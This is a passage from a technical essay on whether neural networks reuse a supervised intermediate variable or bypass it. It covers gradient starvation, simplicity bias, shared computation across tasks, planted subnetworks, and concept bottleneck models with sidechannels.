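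Even when h is learned early, the route through it grows slowly if the auxiliary loss leaves h well below its natural size. The weight that reads h then gets a weak training signal, and each increase in that weight adds less to the answer, so the route's growth rate scales with the square of h's size. When h is ready from the start, its final share is 88% at half its natural size and 48% at a third.

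The head start also depends on h needing only one weight. If reading h also takes a chain of two weights, both chains always grow by the same percentage, so the ratio between them never changes. Starting weights of 0.02 for h and 0.01 for p then give final shares of 80% and 20%. With three weights in each chain, the larger chain grows by a larger percentage, and the same starting weights leave p with less than 0.01% of the answer. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) describes a similar effect in an idealised model of a network that divides its inputs among several subnetworks, or experts. An expert with a tiny early advantage receives more of the input, improves faster and so receives still more, until it handles all of it.

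### Pretrained models and slow auxiliary losses

When a network starts from random weights, any route that competes with h is very weak, so a short delay in fitting h matters little. But a pretrained model may already contain a partial route to the answer when supervision begins. Suppose this route runs through p and starts at a strength of 0.1. If h is accurate immediately, 64% of the answer will come through h. If the auxiliary loss needs one more time unit to fit h, that share falls to about 25%. In a network trained from scratch, the same delay lowers the share by less than one percentage point.

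If the pretrained model already answers the training questions correctly, r is zero and u stays at zero. The auxiliary loss then produces a readable h that nothing downstream uses. On this account, reuse is least likely when engineers add supervision to a task the model can already do, and more likely on tasks where the model's existing routes fail.

Developers also control how quickly h becomes accurate. If doubling λ, the weight on the auxiliary loss, halved the time to fit h from 4.6 to 2.3, the share through h would rise from 22% to 94%. Holding back the answer loss until h is accurate would raise the share further, and some latent-reasoning systems also train in stages. A quantity that is hard to compute takes longer to fit at any λ, which gives the network time to learn a shortcut from the answer loss if the data offers one.

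The rival solution's slow start is a well-established feature of layered networks. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) showed that deep linear networks go through long plateaus followed by sudden improvements, and that they converge faster from pretrained weights than from random ones. A long plateau gives the auxiliary loss time to take effect, but pretraining can eliminate that time.

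Early training can also matter in a way the two-route model leaves out. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022) found that disturbing a network early in training can permanently impair its ability to combine two sources of information. Even deep linear networks had such critical periods, while shallow ones did not. A late h might therefore do worse in a deep network than the table suggests, although a source of input isn't quite the same as a supervised state.

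### How one feature starves another

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for the idea that early success cuts off later learning. In that analysis, features that appear in many training examples reduce the gradient available to rarer ones, so the network learns those more slowly.

Pezeshki and colleagues developed the idea in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which falls as the network gives the correct answer a higher score. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When the crescents interlocked, the network learned a curved boundary that depended on both coordinates. When they moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight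 decay, dropout and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

Their theorem covers two features whose learning is coupled, in a simplified network that responds linearly to changes in its weights. Strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. Their remedy penalises large output scores instead of large weights, so that one feature can't raise the score until the error nearly disappears. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the label in 80 to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Accuracy on the test images was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the remedy, compared with 73.0% for a network trained without colour. The researchers tuned all the methods on the test images, so these results are better evidence that starvation can be relieved than of how well the remedy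 would work elsewhere.

Networks trained with the remedy still learned the colour, but they also learned the shape of the digits, which ordinarily trained networks had largely left unused. Starvation makes the answer more likely to come from h if the network learns h before the other feature, and less likely if it learns h after.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on pictures in which two features, such as colour and shape, both predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks represented colour much better than shape, and shape much better than texture. Before training, a linear probe on a network with random weights could already read colour best and texture worst. In some layers, training made the less favoured feature harder to read than it had been at the start.

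They also tested whether the network would rely more on an easy feature or on a harder, more reliable one. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature, while the hard one required combining digits non-linearly. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time.

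A supervised variable resembles the easy feature in these experiments because the auxiliary loss makes it linearly readable. But h becomes readable only after training with the auxiliary loss, whereas colour was readable before training began. In a pretrained model, p may be readable first.

Networks can almost completely ignore the harder feature. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which every input coordinate predicted the label perfectly, but one separated the classes with a single threshold and the others only with several alternating bands. Networks relied on the single-threshold coordinate alone, even when there were 249 banded ones. The researchers tested this by replacing coordinates with values from other examples, much like a swap test on the inputs. Performance fell to chance when they replaced the single-threshold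 coordinate, but did not change when they replaced all the banded ones.

When the simple coordinate was removed, the same networks learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy, so they had the capacity to use them. When the simple coordinate was present but only 95% reliable, the networks still relied on it and made avoidable errors on about 5% of new examples. Shah and colleagues proved that, in a theoretical version of the task, the weight on the harder coordinate barely changes from its starting value, much as v stays near 0.01 when h is ready from the start.

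*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody has a general definition of a "feature", so researchers test this bias on artificial tasks where they can put the features in by hand. The competing features in these tasks were also different properties of the input, while h and p are two copies of one quantity. The copies are equally reliable, so a difference in reliability can't pull the network back to one of them.

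### Shared pathways learn faster

Networks can also learn a computation sooner because it serves several purposes. Saxe and colleagues studied linear networks with *gates* that turn pathways on and off for each input, which lets the network as a whole compute non-linear functions. Each weight's training signal is a sum over all the pathways that run through it. Each pathway contributes the error at its output multiplied by the other weights along it. That error depends on every active pathway ending at the same output, so one pathway can reduce the error and leave a smaller training signal for another.

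The main example has M kinds of input and M kinds of output, and the network must learn the same mapping for every input-output pair. It could build a separate pathway for each of the M² pairs or send them all through one shared hidden layer. Both solutions reach zero training error. In the shared solution, the hidden weights receive a signal from every pair, so they grow faster and the shared pathway comes to dominate.

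Saxe and colleagues checked this by training networks on only some of the input-output pairs and testing them on the rest. A network can succeed on the untrained pairs only if it shares a representation across the different kinds of input. With ten kinds of input and output, sharing became reliable once they trained about 40% of the pairs. The figure was the same for handwritten digits and small photographs with rotated inputs and permuted output labels. Sharing also required small starting weights. Networks with large starting weights learned the trained pairs just as well but failed on the untrained ones, because each kind of input kept its own random representation.

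This gives reuse a further advantage when the variable is supervised. If the answer depends on h, both the auxiliary loss and the answer loss train the part of the network that computes h, while only the answer loss trains p. The advantage is modest, because the sum has only two uses, the auxiliary output and the answer, compared with up to a hundred pairs in the example. Sharing the computation of a+b also doesn't by itself make the answer depend on the supervised state.

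### What recent work confirms and limits

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, extended the race to networks with ReLU units. They gave a network of 128 hidden units a task it could solve with either a straight boundary or a more complicated one, and calculated how long each solution would take to learn. The network closely followed whichever was faster. When they narrowed the gap between the classes, the complicated solution became faster well before the straight boundary stopped working, and the network switched to it. In a larger task with several contexts, the networks reused hidden units across contexts, but the units didn't divide into neat modules.

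*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies gradient starvation to transformers. It argues that the loss has higher curvature along directions that encode grammar than along those that encode meaning, so grammar dominates the updates and the network learns meaning much more slowly. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) describes networks that start with near-zero weights and first reach a solution that uses only one of two sensors. In its toy example, the network first learns the sensor that reduces the error less, so the input learned first is not always the more useful one. These networks eventually learn to use both sensors, which reduces the error further, whereas using a second copy of the same sum would not.

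The choice of optimiser limits the argument more seriously. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 use. Muon rescales each update so that all its directions have about the same size. Gradient descent learns features one after another, strongest first, whereas Muon learns them all at the same speed.

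One study repeated the task of Saxe and colleagues with seven kinds of input and output, training each kind of input with only two kinds of output. With gradient descent, the network learned a shared representation that also worked on untrained pairs. With a simplified version of the Muon optimiser, the network also reached zero training error, but it memorised the trained pairs separately. In another experiment, every image contained a handwritten digit and a bright pixel whose position indicated the label. The network trained with gradient descent relied more on the digit, while the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel.

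If u and v in the two-route model grow at the same rate whatever the size of their gradients, and h is ready from the start, 61% of the answer comes through h and 39% through the rival. Under gradient descent, the rival's share is less than 0.1%. This calculation exaggerates the effect because it treats each weight as its own matrix, whereas Muon rescales whole matrices. Adam, the optimiser used to train many language models, also adjusts each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients, so it might increase the rival's share too. But Hermann and Lampinen trained their image networks with Adam and still found that one feature dominated.

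The model also assumes that the error can reach zero. Under cross-entropy it never does, because a higher score for the right answer always lowers the loss a little further. With two possible answers and h ready from the start, the rival in the two-route model supplies 18% of the score after about 150 time units and half of it after about 5,700. Most networks have a final layer that can raise the scores from both routes together, which would greatly slow the growth in the rival's share. Still, a swap test run soon after the network reaches full accuracy might give a different result from one run much later in training.

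Transformers sometimes change strategy late in training. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a model first learned to answer from the examples in its prompt, but this strategy faded as the model came to rely on associations stored in its weights. When the researchers made the prompt examples match the question exactly, the first strategy persisted. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) gives equations for a similar shift, in which strength moves from one component to another while the total stays nearly constant. A network could shift from p to h in this way if something favours h.

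Random variation between training batches might be enough to move a network away from the solution it learned first. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), the noise and finite step size of practical training can erase structure left over from the starting weights, whereas idealised smooth training may preserve it. More data is less likely to move the network. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, found that networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the dataset grows, but only when the complex feature predicts the data better by enough to justify its complexity. A larger dataset could therefore draw a network away from an unreliable shortcut and towards h, but not away from an accurate second copy of h.

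Language models complicate the assumption of a single shared error because they predict every word of a text. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) separates the training signal for a feature into a direct part, a part from *pre-caching* (work done at one word for the benefit of later ones) and a part from sharing. A second copy of the linking fact in a two-step question could keep growing after h has eliminated the error in the final answer, because predictions elsewhere in the text still depend on it.

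Researchers could test the schedule dependence by training the same network several times, switching on the auxiliary loss at a different point in each run, and measuring the share of reliance with swaps. Under the two-route model, the share should be much lower in runs where the loss is switched on after the rival route has formed. If the share is the same in every run, the order of learning doesn't determine whether that network reuses the intermediate variable or computes in parallel.

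## Do networks share a computation they need twice?

A network that needs a computation twice can share it in two ways. It can pass different numbers through the same weights, as a program does when it calls one function twice, or it can compute a result once and read it in two places. Reusing a supervised variable is the second kind of sharing, because the probe reads the same stored result that the network uses to compute its answer. Most experiments on sharing compare the weights or components that two tasks rely on, so their relevance to supervised variables depends on how similar the two kinds of sharing are.

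### One operation, two sets of weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, gave networks a simple task in which sharing would help. The inputs were four two-digit numbers, a, b, c and d, and the outputs were a+b and c+d, both modulo 100. Each pair had its own input and output units. Both additions are the same operation on numbers from the same range, so one adder in the middle of the network could compute both.

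The researchers trained a network on both sums and froze its weights. They then attached an on-off switch to every weight and trained only the switches, aiming for correct answers to a+b with as few weights on as possible. The weights that stayed on form a *mask*, a part of the network that can compute a+b by itself. Turning off only those weights shows whether the network also needs them to compute c+d.

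| Network | Accuracy on a+b without its weights | Accuracy on c+d without those weights |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | 4% | 96% |

Guessing would score 1%. When the researchers removed the weights for c+d instead, the result reversed, with 92 to 99% accuracy on a+b. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which runs the same weights at every time step and carries a memory forward, so it could have used one adder for both sums in turn. A feedforward network can't do that in a single pass, so the researchers gave it one pair at a time and set the other inputs to zero.

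A shared adder would be easy to build by hand, by giving c and d the same first-layer weights as a and b. But training starts from random weights, so the same digit produces different patterns when it arrives as a and as c, and the loss doesn't push those patterns together. Csordás and colleagues similarly explain that to share a module, a network has to bring data to it in a common form and send the result to the right place, and that an ordinary network has to do this routing with the same weights that transform the data. A shared adder would also have only two uses, far fewer than the shared pathway that Saxe and colleagues studied.

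In a companion experiment, one set of input and output units served both addition and multiplication. These networks shared more weights near the inputs and outputs and fewer in the middle. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where data enters and leaves than on how similar the operations are. Their double-addition result is therefore weak evidence against reuse of a supervised variable, because the probe and the answer both start from the same a and b. The result matters more for a transformer whose supervised state is at one word while the answer comes from another, because the network then has to move the value between them.

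They also tested the argument from spare capacity. A network learned to recognise handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. A new first layer can undo the shuffle, so all the later layers could stay the same. The researchers froze the weights that each task used and always allowed a new first layer, but the network still used free weights for the later layers. It shared many weights only once a layer had no free ones left. When the researchers set the switches so that old weights began with an 88% chance of being on, compared with about 27% for free weights, the later layers shared substantially. So the network could share the later layers, but it had to be biased towards doing so. The frozen weights also couldn't adapt to the new task, which may have made them less useful than they would be in ordinary training.

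The pattern extended to transformers that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. Csordás and colleagues trained the transformers on every combination of commands, then fitted masks using only some of the combinations. The masks removed weights that the other combinations needed, even though the same rules govern all of them. The transformers had evidently learned some combinations separately.

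### Two tasks on the same inputs

Lippl and Lindsey's experiments are closer to training with an auxiliary loss, because the auxiliary and main tasks share inputs and hidden layers. To test their theory of shared features, they generated answers with a small "teacher" network whose features they knew, then trained other networks to reproduce those answers. They supplied 1,024 auxiliary examples and varied the number of main-task examples.

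When the teacher used the same six features for both tasks, networks trained on both, either jointly or by learning the auxiliary task first and then fine-tuning, predicted the main task better than networks trained on it alone. Freezing the auxiliary features and training only a new read-out did better still, as expected when the old features are exactly the right ones. When only some of the features matched, joint training and fine-tuning both did better than freezing, so the networks evidently used the old features and added the missing ones.

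When the features for the two tasks were close but not identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9, fine-tuning still helped, but joint training helped only when main-task examples were scarce. This agrees with the theory's prediction that joint training gives each of the two directions its own neurons. This separation could be a problem for supervised variables, because people choose the labels. If the labels measure something slightly different from what the network needs to compute the answer, it may represent the labelled quantity for the probe and build its own version for the answer.

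Lippl and Lindsey also trained image classifiers to tell two categories apart, with 98 other categories as the auxiliary task. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, both joint training and fine-tuning improved accuracy for a given number of examples. In a vision transformer, only fine-tuning clearly helped. All these comparisons measure accuracy on new data, which is good evidence that the auxiliary task shaped the features behind the main answer. They don't test whether the main answer depends on the same state as the auxiliary output.

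### Shared attention heads in language models

Evidence from a pretrained language model looks more favourable to sharing. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) studied GPT2-Medium on two tasks that look unrelated. In one, two people are together, one gives something away, and the model must name the recipient. In the other, a text lists three objects with their colours, and the model must give the colour of one of them.

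The researchers looked for the *attention heads* behind each answer. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one word to another. In a swap test along a single path, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on a different input, let the change reach only selected later parts of the model, and measured the effect on the answer.

In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late "mover" heads copy a word from the text into the answer. In the names task, "inhibition" heads in between signal which name the mover heads should ignore. In the colours task, "content gatherer" heads signal which object the question is about. The two tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important heads (78%). Other tasks overlapped less with these two. Of the components GPT2-Medium used to pick a plausible end year for an event, only 17 to 22% also appeared in the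 names or colours task. For naming capital cities, the overlap was 25%, mostly because that task used some of the same mover heads.

GPT2-Medium named the right colour only 49.6% of the time, and the missing step was one it already performed in the names task. The inhibition heads were active, but they acted on all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. Accuracy rose to 93.7% when the researchers forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours: three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The researchers had to know the answer to do this, so the model couldn't have made the same gain unaided. But the mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the names task, so the connection between the inhibition and mover heads works in both tasks.

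Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model computes which object the question is about too late for the inhibition heads to use it. A supervised variable h could go unused for the same reason if the auxiliary loss makes it accurate only in a layer after the components that could have used it.

The overlap shrank in larger models. In GPT2-Large, the two tasks shared five of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer. In GPT2-XL they shared none, although several heads did similar work in both tasks. The researchers suggest that larger models offer more paths to the same answer. The check was preliminary, but its result is what we would expect if spare capacity encourages duplicate computations.

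These are old models, and studies of newer ones have mixed results. Most measure overlap as the number of parts two tasks share divided by the number that either uses. On that scale, the 25 of 32 heads score 0.78. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that any two of its rating tasks shared about half or more of their components in Gemma-3-12B. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares the connections between components, and found that few pairs of tasks overlapped even moderately. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country scored only 0.43. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), even variants of a single task averaged between 0.30 and 0.66.

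How much two tasks appear to share depends on the size of the parts that researchers compare. Using one common method, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 between the components for any two tasks in Gemma-2 models. Giving the recipient's name and solving Boolean logic problems apparently needed identical components. At the level of single neurons, the overlap was at most 0.19 in every model, except for two closely related sets of exam questions. Two tasks can therefore use the same components without sharing much of the computation inside them. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) measures sharing more directly by testing how well the connections found for one task perform the other.

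Two tasks may also share computation because their answers have the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found partial reuse between a symbolic and a natural-language version of a task, but notes that both end in yes or no, so they may share only that last step. The names and colours tasks likewise both end by copying a word from the text. The 2026 paper advises against assuming that reuse will either occur or fail in a new setting.

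### Planting the computation first

In the two-route model of learning, h supplied nearly all of the answer when it was accurate from the start. Zhang, Lepori and Pavlick (2023), in *Instilling Inductive Biases with Subnetworks*, similarly gave networks a working computation before training. They trained small transformers on a + ab modulo 7 and used masks to find the weights that compute ab, which made up 3 to 8% of the weights in the layers they searched. They then copied these weights into a new network, froze them, initialized the rest randomly and trained the network on a² + ab.

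The first 1,000 training examples did not determine the rule, because the two inputs were equal in all of them. For a = b = 3, the rules a² + ab, 2a², 2b² and a² + b² all give 4 modulo 7, but for a = 3 and b = 5 they give 3, 4, 1 and 6. The researchers then added examples with unequal inputs and counted how many the network needed.

With 1,000 such examples, networks with the planted computation were almost perfect, while networks trained from scratch averaged 50.6% accuracy. The networks trained from scratch never became perfect, even with 10,000 examples. Copying the whole trained network worked no better than copying the small part that computes ab. Copying a random selection of the same number of weights also helped, but reaching perfect accuracy then took about six times as much data.

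The randomly selected weights did much better when training could adjust them, about as well as a copy of the whole network, so some of the benefit comes from starting with useful weights. The planted computation of ab did equally well frozen or adjustable, and better than the randomly selected weights in both cases. This suggests that the new network used the computation unchanged. But the evidence is how fast the network learned. Swapping the planted result for a different value would have tested directly whether the network depended on it.

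Other planted computations helped less. Planting a² for the same target, a² + ab, gave a small and unstable gain, and the networks never became perfect. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a² came from a network trained on a² + b², which never has to combine its two inputs. Another possible reason is that the new network hardly needed the planted a², because the training data already supplied it for every number. The examples with equal inputs give 2a² modulo 7, and multiplying that by 4 recovers a². For a = 3, the answer 4 becomes 16, which is 2 modulo 7, the same as 9.

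For a³ + ab, planting ab helped much more than planting a², which Zhang and colleagues had chosen as an irrelevant computation. Planting a² still worked better than random weights, but it may have been relevant, since a³ is a·a².

They also planted either a² or a+b for a² − b², which a network can compute from the squares or as (a+b)·(a−b). Both sped up learning, a+b more than a². The one-layer model that Lepori and colleagues examined used the squares without any planted variable. Planting a+b might lead a network to use the product instead, but faster learning alone doesn't show which method it uses.

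In a test with photographs, Zhang and colleagues planted a subnetwork that recognises objects by shape. They found the subnetwork using images in which each region was filled with its average colour, which removes texture. After training on ordinary photographs, a ResNet-18 with the planted subnetwork classified 55.6% of the textureless images correctly, compared with 24.7% for one trained from scratch. Although the network could have learned to use texture instead during this training, it evidently still relied partly on shape. The subnetwork alone had scored 73.8% before the transfer, which suggests that the newly trained weights made the whole network less dependent on shape.

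A planted feature may not keep its form if later training can change it. An informal experiment used Domineering, a board game in which one player places dominoes vertically and the other horizontally. The experimenter trained a small transformer to play and also to represent, for each region of the board, the number of legal vertical moves minus the number of legal horizontal ones. They copied this small model into the first three layers of a larger transformer, whose added parts had no effect at first. They then trained the larger model only to play the game, with no auxiliary loss.

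The embedded network made the larger model learn faster, but most of the readable feature disappeared. After training, a linear probe on the third layer explained about 33% of the variation in the move counts, compared with 28% in large models trained from scratch. It's unclear whether any difference would last, because there were three runs per condition and the gap was still shrinking. One fitted curve implied that the gap would vanish, and another implied that about four percentage points would remain. The experimenter didn't test whether the larger model used the feature. At least in this game, training without the auxiliary loss did little to keep the move counts linearly readable.

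### Better predictions from a probed state

Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, kept the auxiliary loss on throughout training. An LSTM learned to predict what would happen next in Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. Its only input was compressed distance measurements to the nearest obstacles. The auxiliary loss was the error of a linear probe that predicted the bird's height, vertical speed and angle from the LSTM's hidden state. The weight λ on this loss ranged from 0 to 64, with 20 runs at each setting.

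Prediction error kept falling as λ rose to 64, even though such a heavy auxiliary loss could have competed with prediction. A network trained with the probe predicted about as well as one twice the size trained without it. When the networks ran on their own predictions, the supervised ones stayed accurate for longer while the bird was between pipes, but not while it was passing through a pair.

The network may predict better because it uses the supervised height and speed instead of spending capacity on working them out again, or because the auxiliary loss improves earlier features that feed the probe and the prediction separately. Quantities that the probe wasn't trained to read also became easier to read, so the auxiliary loss changed more than three directions in the state. It made training more stable too. Among networks with 256 hidden units, 62.5% of those with the probe reached the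 500th pass through the data without diverging, compared with 10% of those without it. All of these effects could occur without the prediction depending on the directions that the probe reads.

To help settle this, one could copy the bird's vertical speed from another game into the hidden state and check whether the predicted distances change to match. It would be best to check the prediction made immediately after the swap, because an LSTM has a separate memory, the cell state, which could restore the original speed at the next step.

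### Where sharing happens

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to credit any one of them for the result:

| Experiment | Same inputs for both uses? | Computation there first? | Cost of repeating it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two additions | No | No | Low | Almost entirely separate weights |
| Auxiliary and main task, trained jointly | Yes | No | Low | Sharing when the features are identical |
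| Names and colours | No, but similar steps | Unknown | High | 25 of 32 heads shared |
| Planted ab | Yes | Yes, frozen | High | Much faster learning |
| Planted a² | Yes | Yes, frozen | Low | Small, unstable gain |
| Planted move counts | Yes | Yes, adjustable | Low | Feature mostly lost its linear form |
| Flappy Bird | Yes | No | Needs memory of earlier steps | Better prediction, reliance untested |

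A supervised variable usually has the common inputs that seem to encourage sharing, but the network could still use a separate copy of the result to compute the answer. The two additions don't test this possibility, because a+b and c+d are different results and the network couldn't use one in place of the other.

Networks are probably also more likely to reuse a quantity if it takes many layers or a long memory to compute. A network can easily add two numbers again, but to work out a bird's speed a second time, it would have to track that speed over several time steps. None of these experiments varied only how hard the quantity was to compute. The comparison between planting ab and planting a² comes closest, but those two computations also came from networks trained on different tasks.

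## Concept models that have a second route to the answer

The Flappy Bird networks predicted better when an auxiliary loss made them represent the bird's speed, but nothing in their design made the prediction depend on that speed. Engineers can force the dependence by giving the last part of a network only the supervised variables. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues did this with knee x-rays in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of their network maps an x-ray to ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs or a narrow joint space, and a second part predicts the severity of arthritis from those ten numbers. Researchers call the supervised variables *concepts* and the design a *concept bottleneck model*. Koh and colleagues built another that distinguishes 200 bird species by 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

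The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On knees, rated for severity from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On birds, the error rate was 19.9%, compared with 17.5%. Correcting just two of the ten predicted concepts to their true values reduced the error on knees from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Koh and colleagues also trained networks with an auxiliary loss on the concepts but no bottleneck. These networks did slightly better than ordinary ones on both tasks, but the correction experiments didn't include them. Their concepts and answer are separate outputs, so editing a predicted concept can't change the answer. Only a swap inside the hidden state could test whether the answer depended on the supervised part of that state.

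A bottleneck fails when the concepts leave out something the answer needs. The usual remedy is a *sidechannel*, an unsupervised route that carries extra information from the image to the answer. Koh and colleagues foresaw that a person could then no longer cleanly correct one concept, because the sidechannel might also be computing it. A model with a sidechannel has both of the routes in dispute, one through the supervised concepts and one that bypasses them, as separate, identifiable parts.

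### Switching the sidechannel off

Designs with sidechannels differ in detail, but Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that they share one form. The network predicts concepts c and a sidechannel signal z from the input x, and a *predictor* combines the two into an answer y:

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x)·p(z|x)·p(y|c,z)

The sum runs over all possible values of c and z, weighted by their probabilities. In many designs the network produces a single value for each, so the sum reduces to running the predictor once.

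In *bottleneck mode*, p(z) replaces p(z|x). The sidechannel still supplies a value, such as its average over the training images, but that value no longer depends on the input image, so all information specific to the image has to come through the concepts. This is the "cut" from the arithmetic example, and it is easy here because the sidechannel is a separate part of the network. The *Sidechannel Independence Score* is the share of inputs whose prediction stays the same in bottleneck mode.

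Debot and Marra use this example to show how precise the score is, but their 95% confidence interval of 58 to 62% is too narrow. Hoeffding's inequality, which they cite, bounds the chance of an error of ε or more by 2·exp(−2nε²) for n images. Setting the bound to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043, so the interval should run from 55.7 to 64.3%. A margin of two percentage points would require about 4,600 images.

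The score also has a floor that depends on the task. Suppose a model ignores the concepts and labels 75% of faces "young". In bottleneck mode, it gives every face the same answer. If that answer is "young", the score is 75%, even though the full model relies only on the sidechannel. Agreement by chance is much rarer when a task has many possible answers.

### What training for accuracy produced

Debot and Marra compared five architectures on two image tasks. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the models judged whether a person was male, young or attractive from attributes such as blond hair, which don't fully determine the answer. In MNIST-Addition, the models added two handwritten digits. The concepts in this task are the digits themselves, so they determine the sum.

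Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on MNIST-Addition with predictors that could easily have added the two digits. The supervised variables were sufficient and usable, but after training the answer still depended heavily on the other route. This counts against the view that a network will use an intermediate result simply because it is available.

Several of the pressures described earlier may have contributed. The concepts and the sidechannel learn at the same time, so the sidechannel can start reducing the error while the network is still misclassifying digits. The concepts also stay wrong on some images, where information taken directly from the pixels helps. With the settings the researchers used, weight decay would have been slow to remove the duplicate. They also stopped the answer loss from training the concepts, which removed the advantage that h has when both losses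 improve it.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to how much the predictions differ between normal and bottleneck mode. With the penalty, what the models achieved on MNIST-Addition depended on the predictor:

| Architecture | How it produces the answer | Adding digits, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Residual Model | Neural network applied to concepts and sidechannel | Accurate with little use of the sidechannel |
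| Concept Embedding Model | Neural network applied to learned vectors, blended according to the concepts | Accurate with little use of the sidechannel |
| Linear Residual Model | Weighted sum of concepts and sidechannel | Either accurate or independent of the sidechannel |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | Logic rule that the sidechannel builds for each image | Either accurate or independent of the sidechannel |
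| Concept Memory Reasoner | One rule that the sidechannel picks from a learned set | Either accurate or independent of the sidechannel |

On CelebA, developers have to choose how much accuracy to give up, since the attributes don't contain the whole answer. The price can be small. The most accurate Linear Residual Model reached 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Its largest weights for judging whether someone was young had been mostly on unlabelled sidechannel numbers, and with the penalty they moved to concepts such as grey hair. (The size of a weight is only a rough guide, because the sidechannel's own scale is arbitrary.)

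A high score doesn't quite prove reuse. A neural network predictor, unlike a weighted sum, could check whether z has the fixed value used in bottleneck mode, then answer from the concepts if it does and from z if it doesn't. If both routes give the right sum, the two modes always agree, so the score is 100% and the penalty is zero. But changing the digits held in the concepts from 2 and 3 to 4 and 5 during normal operation would leave the answer at 5.

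Debot and Marra found that correcting wrong concepts improved accuracy more in models trained with the penalty, so those models probably weren't all behaving this way. Swapping concepts between images while keeping z fixed would settle the question.

### Concepts that suffice but are hard to use

The failures in the table come from predictors that are too simple for the concepts they receive. Debot and Marra illustrate this with exclusive or (XOR), where the answer is 1 when exactly one of two binary concepts, c₁ and c₂, is 1. The concepts determine the answer, but no linear predictor can compute it from them.

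To see why, let the score be w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b, with the answer 1 when the score is positive. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) need positive scores, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be positive. The inputs (0,0) and (1,1) need scores of zero or less, but those scores also add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which can't be both positive and at most zero. A linear predictor can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, so if all four are equally common, a model that always answers correctly can't have a Sidechannel Independence Score above 75%.

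In Debot and Marra's solution, one sidechannel number is 1 when only c₁ is 1, and another is 1 when only c₂ is 1. The predictor adds them and needs no weight on the concepts. With the sidechannel fixed, every input gets the same answer, so the score is 50%.

One sidechannel number would also be enough. If z is 1 when both concepts are 1 and 0 otherwise, then c₁ + c₂ − 2z always gives the right answer. Fixing z at 0 gives a wrong answer only for (1,1), so the score rises to 75%. This model uses its concepts, but correcting a concept can still produce a wrong answer. Suppose the model reads an image as (1,0) and a person changes c₂ to 1. The sidechannel still holds z = 0 from the image, so c₁ + c₂ − 2z comes to 2 and the model answers 1, but the correct answer for (1,1) is 0.

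A linear predictor fails at adding digits in the same way, because these models have a separate yes-or-no output for each possible sum. The output for 5 should be yes for the digits (2,3) and (3,2) and no for (2,2) and (3,3), but a linear score has the same total over the two yes cases as over the two no cases. The problem would disappear if the model chose the sum with the highest score. For example, each candidate sum s could have the score 2s(d₁ + d₂) − s², where d₁ and d₂ are the digits. For 2 and 3, the candidates 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24, so the model correctly chooses 5. This score is linear in the concepts, so changing the output format makes the same concepts sufficient for a linear predictor.

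The Concept Memory Reasoner had a different problem. With enough rules, it could in principle have computed the sums from the concepts, but it didn't learn suitable rules. When Debot and Marra supplied rules from a decision tree, its accuracy and its independence from the sidechannel both became nearly perfect. So a low score can mean that the concepts lack information, that the predictor can't use them, or that the predictor could use them but didn't learn to.

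### Dropping the sidechannel during training

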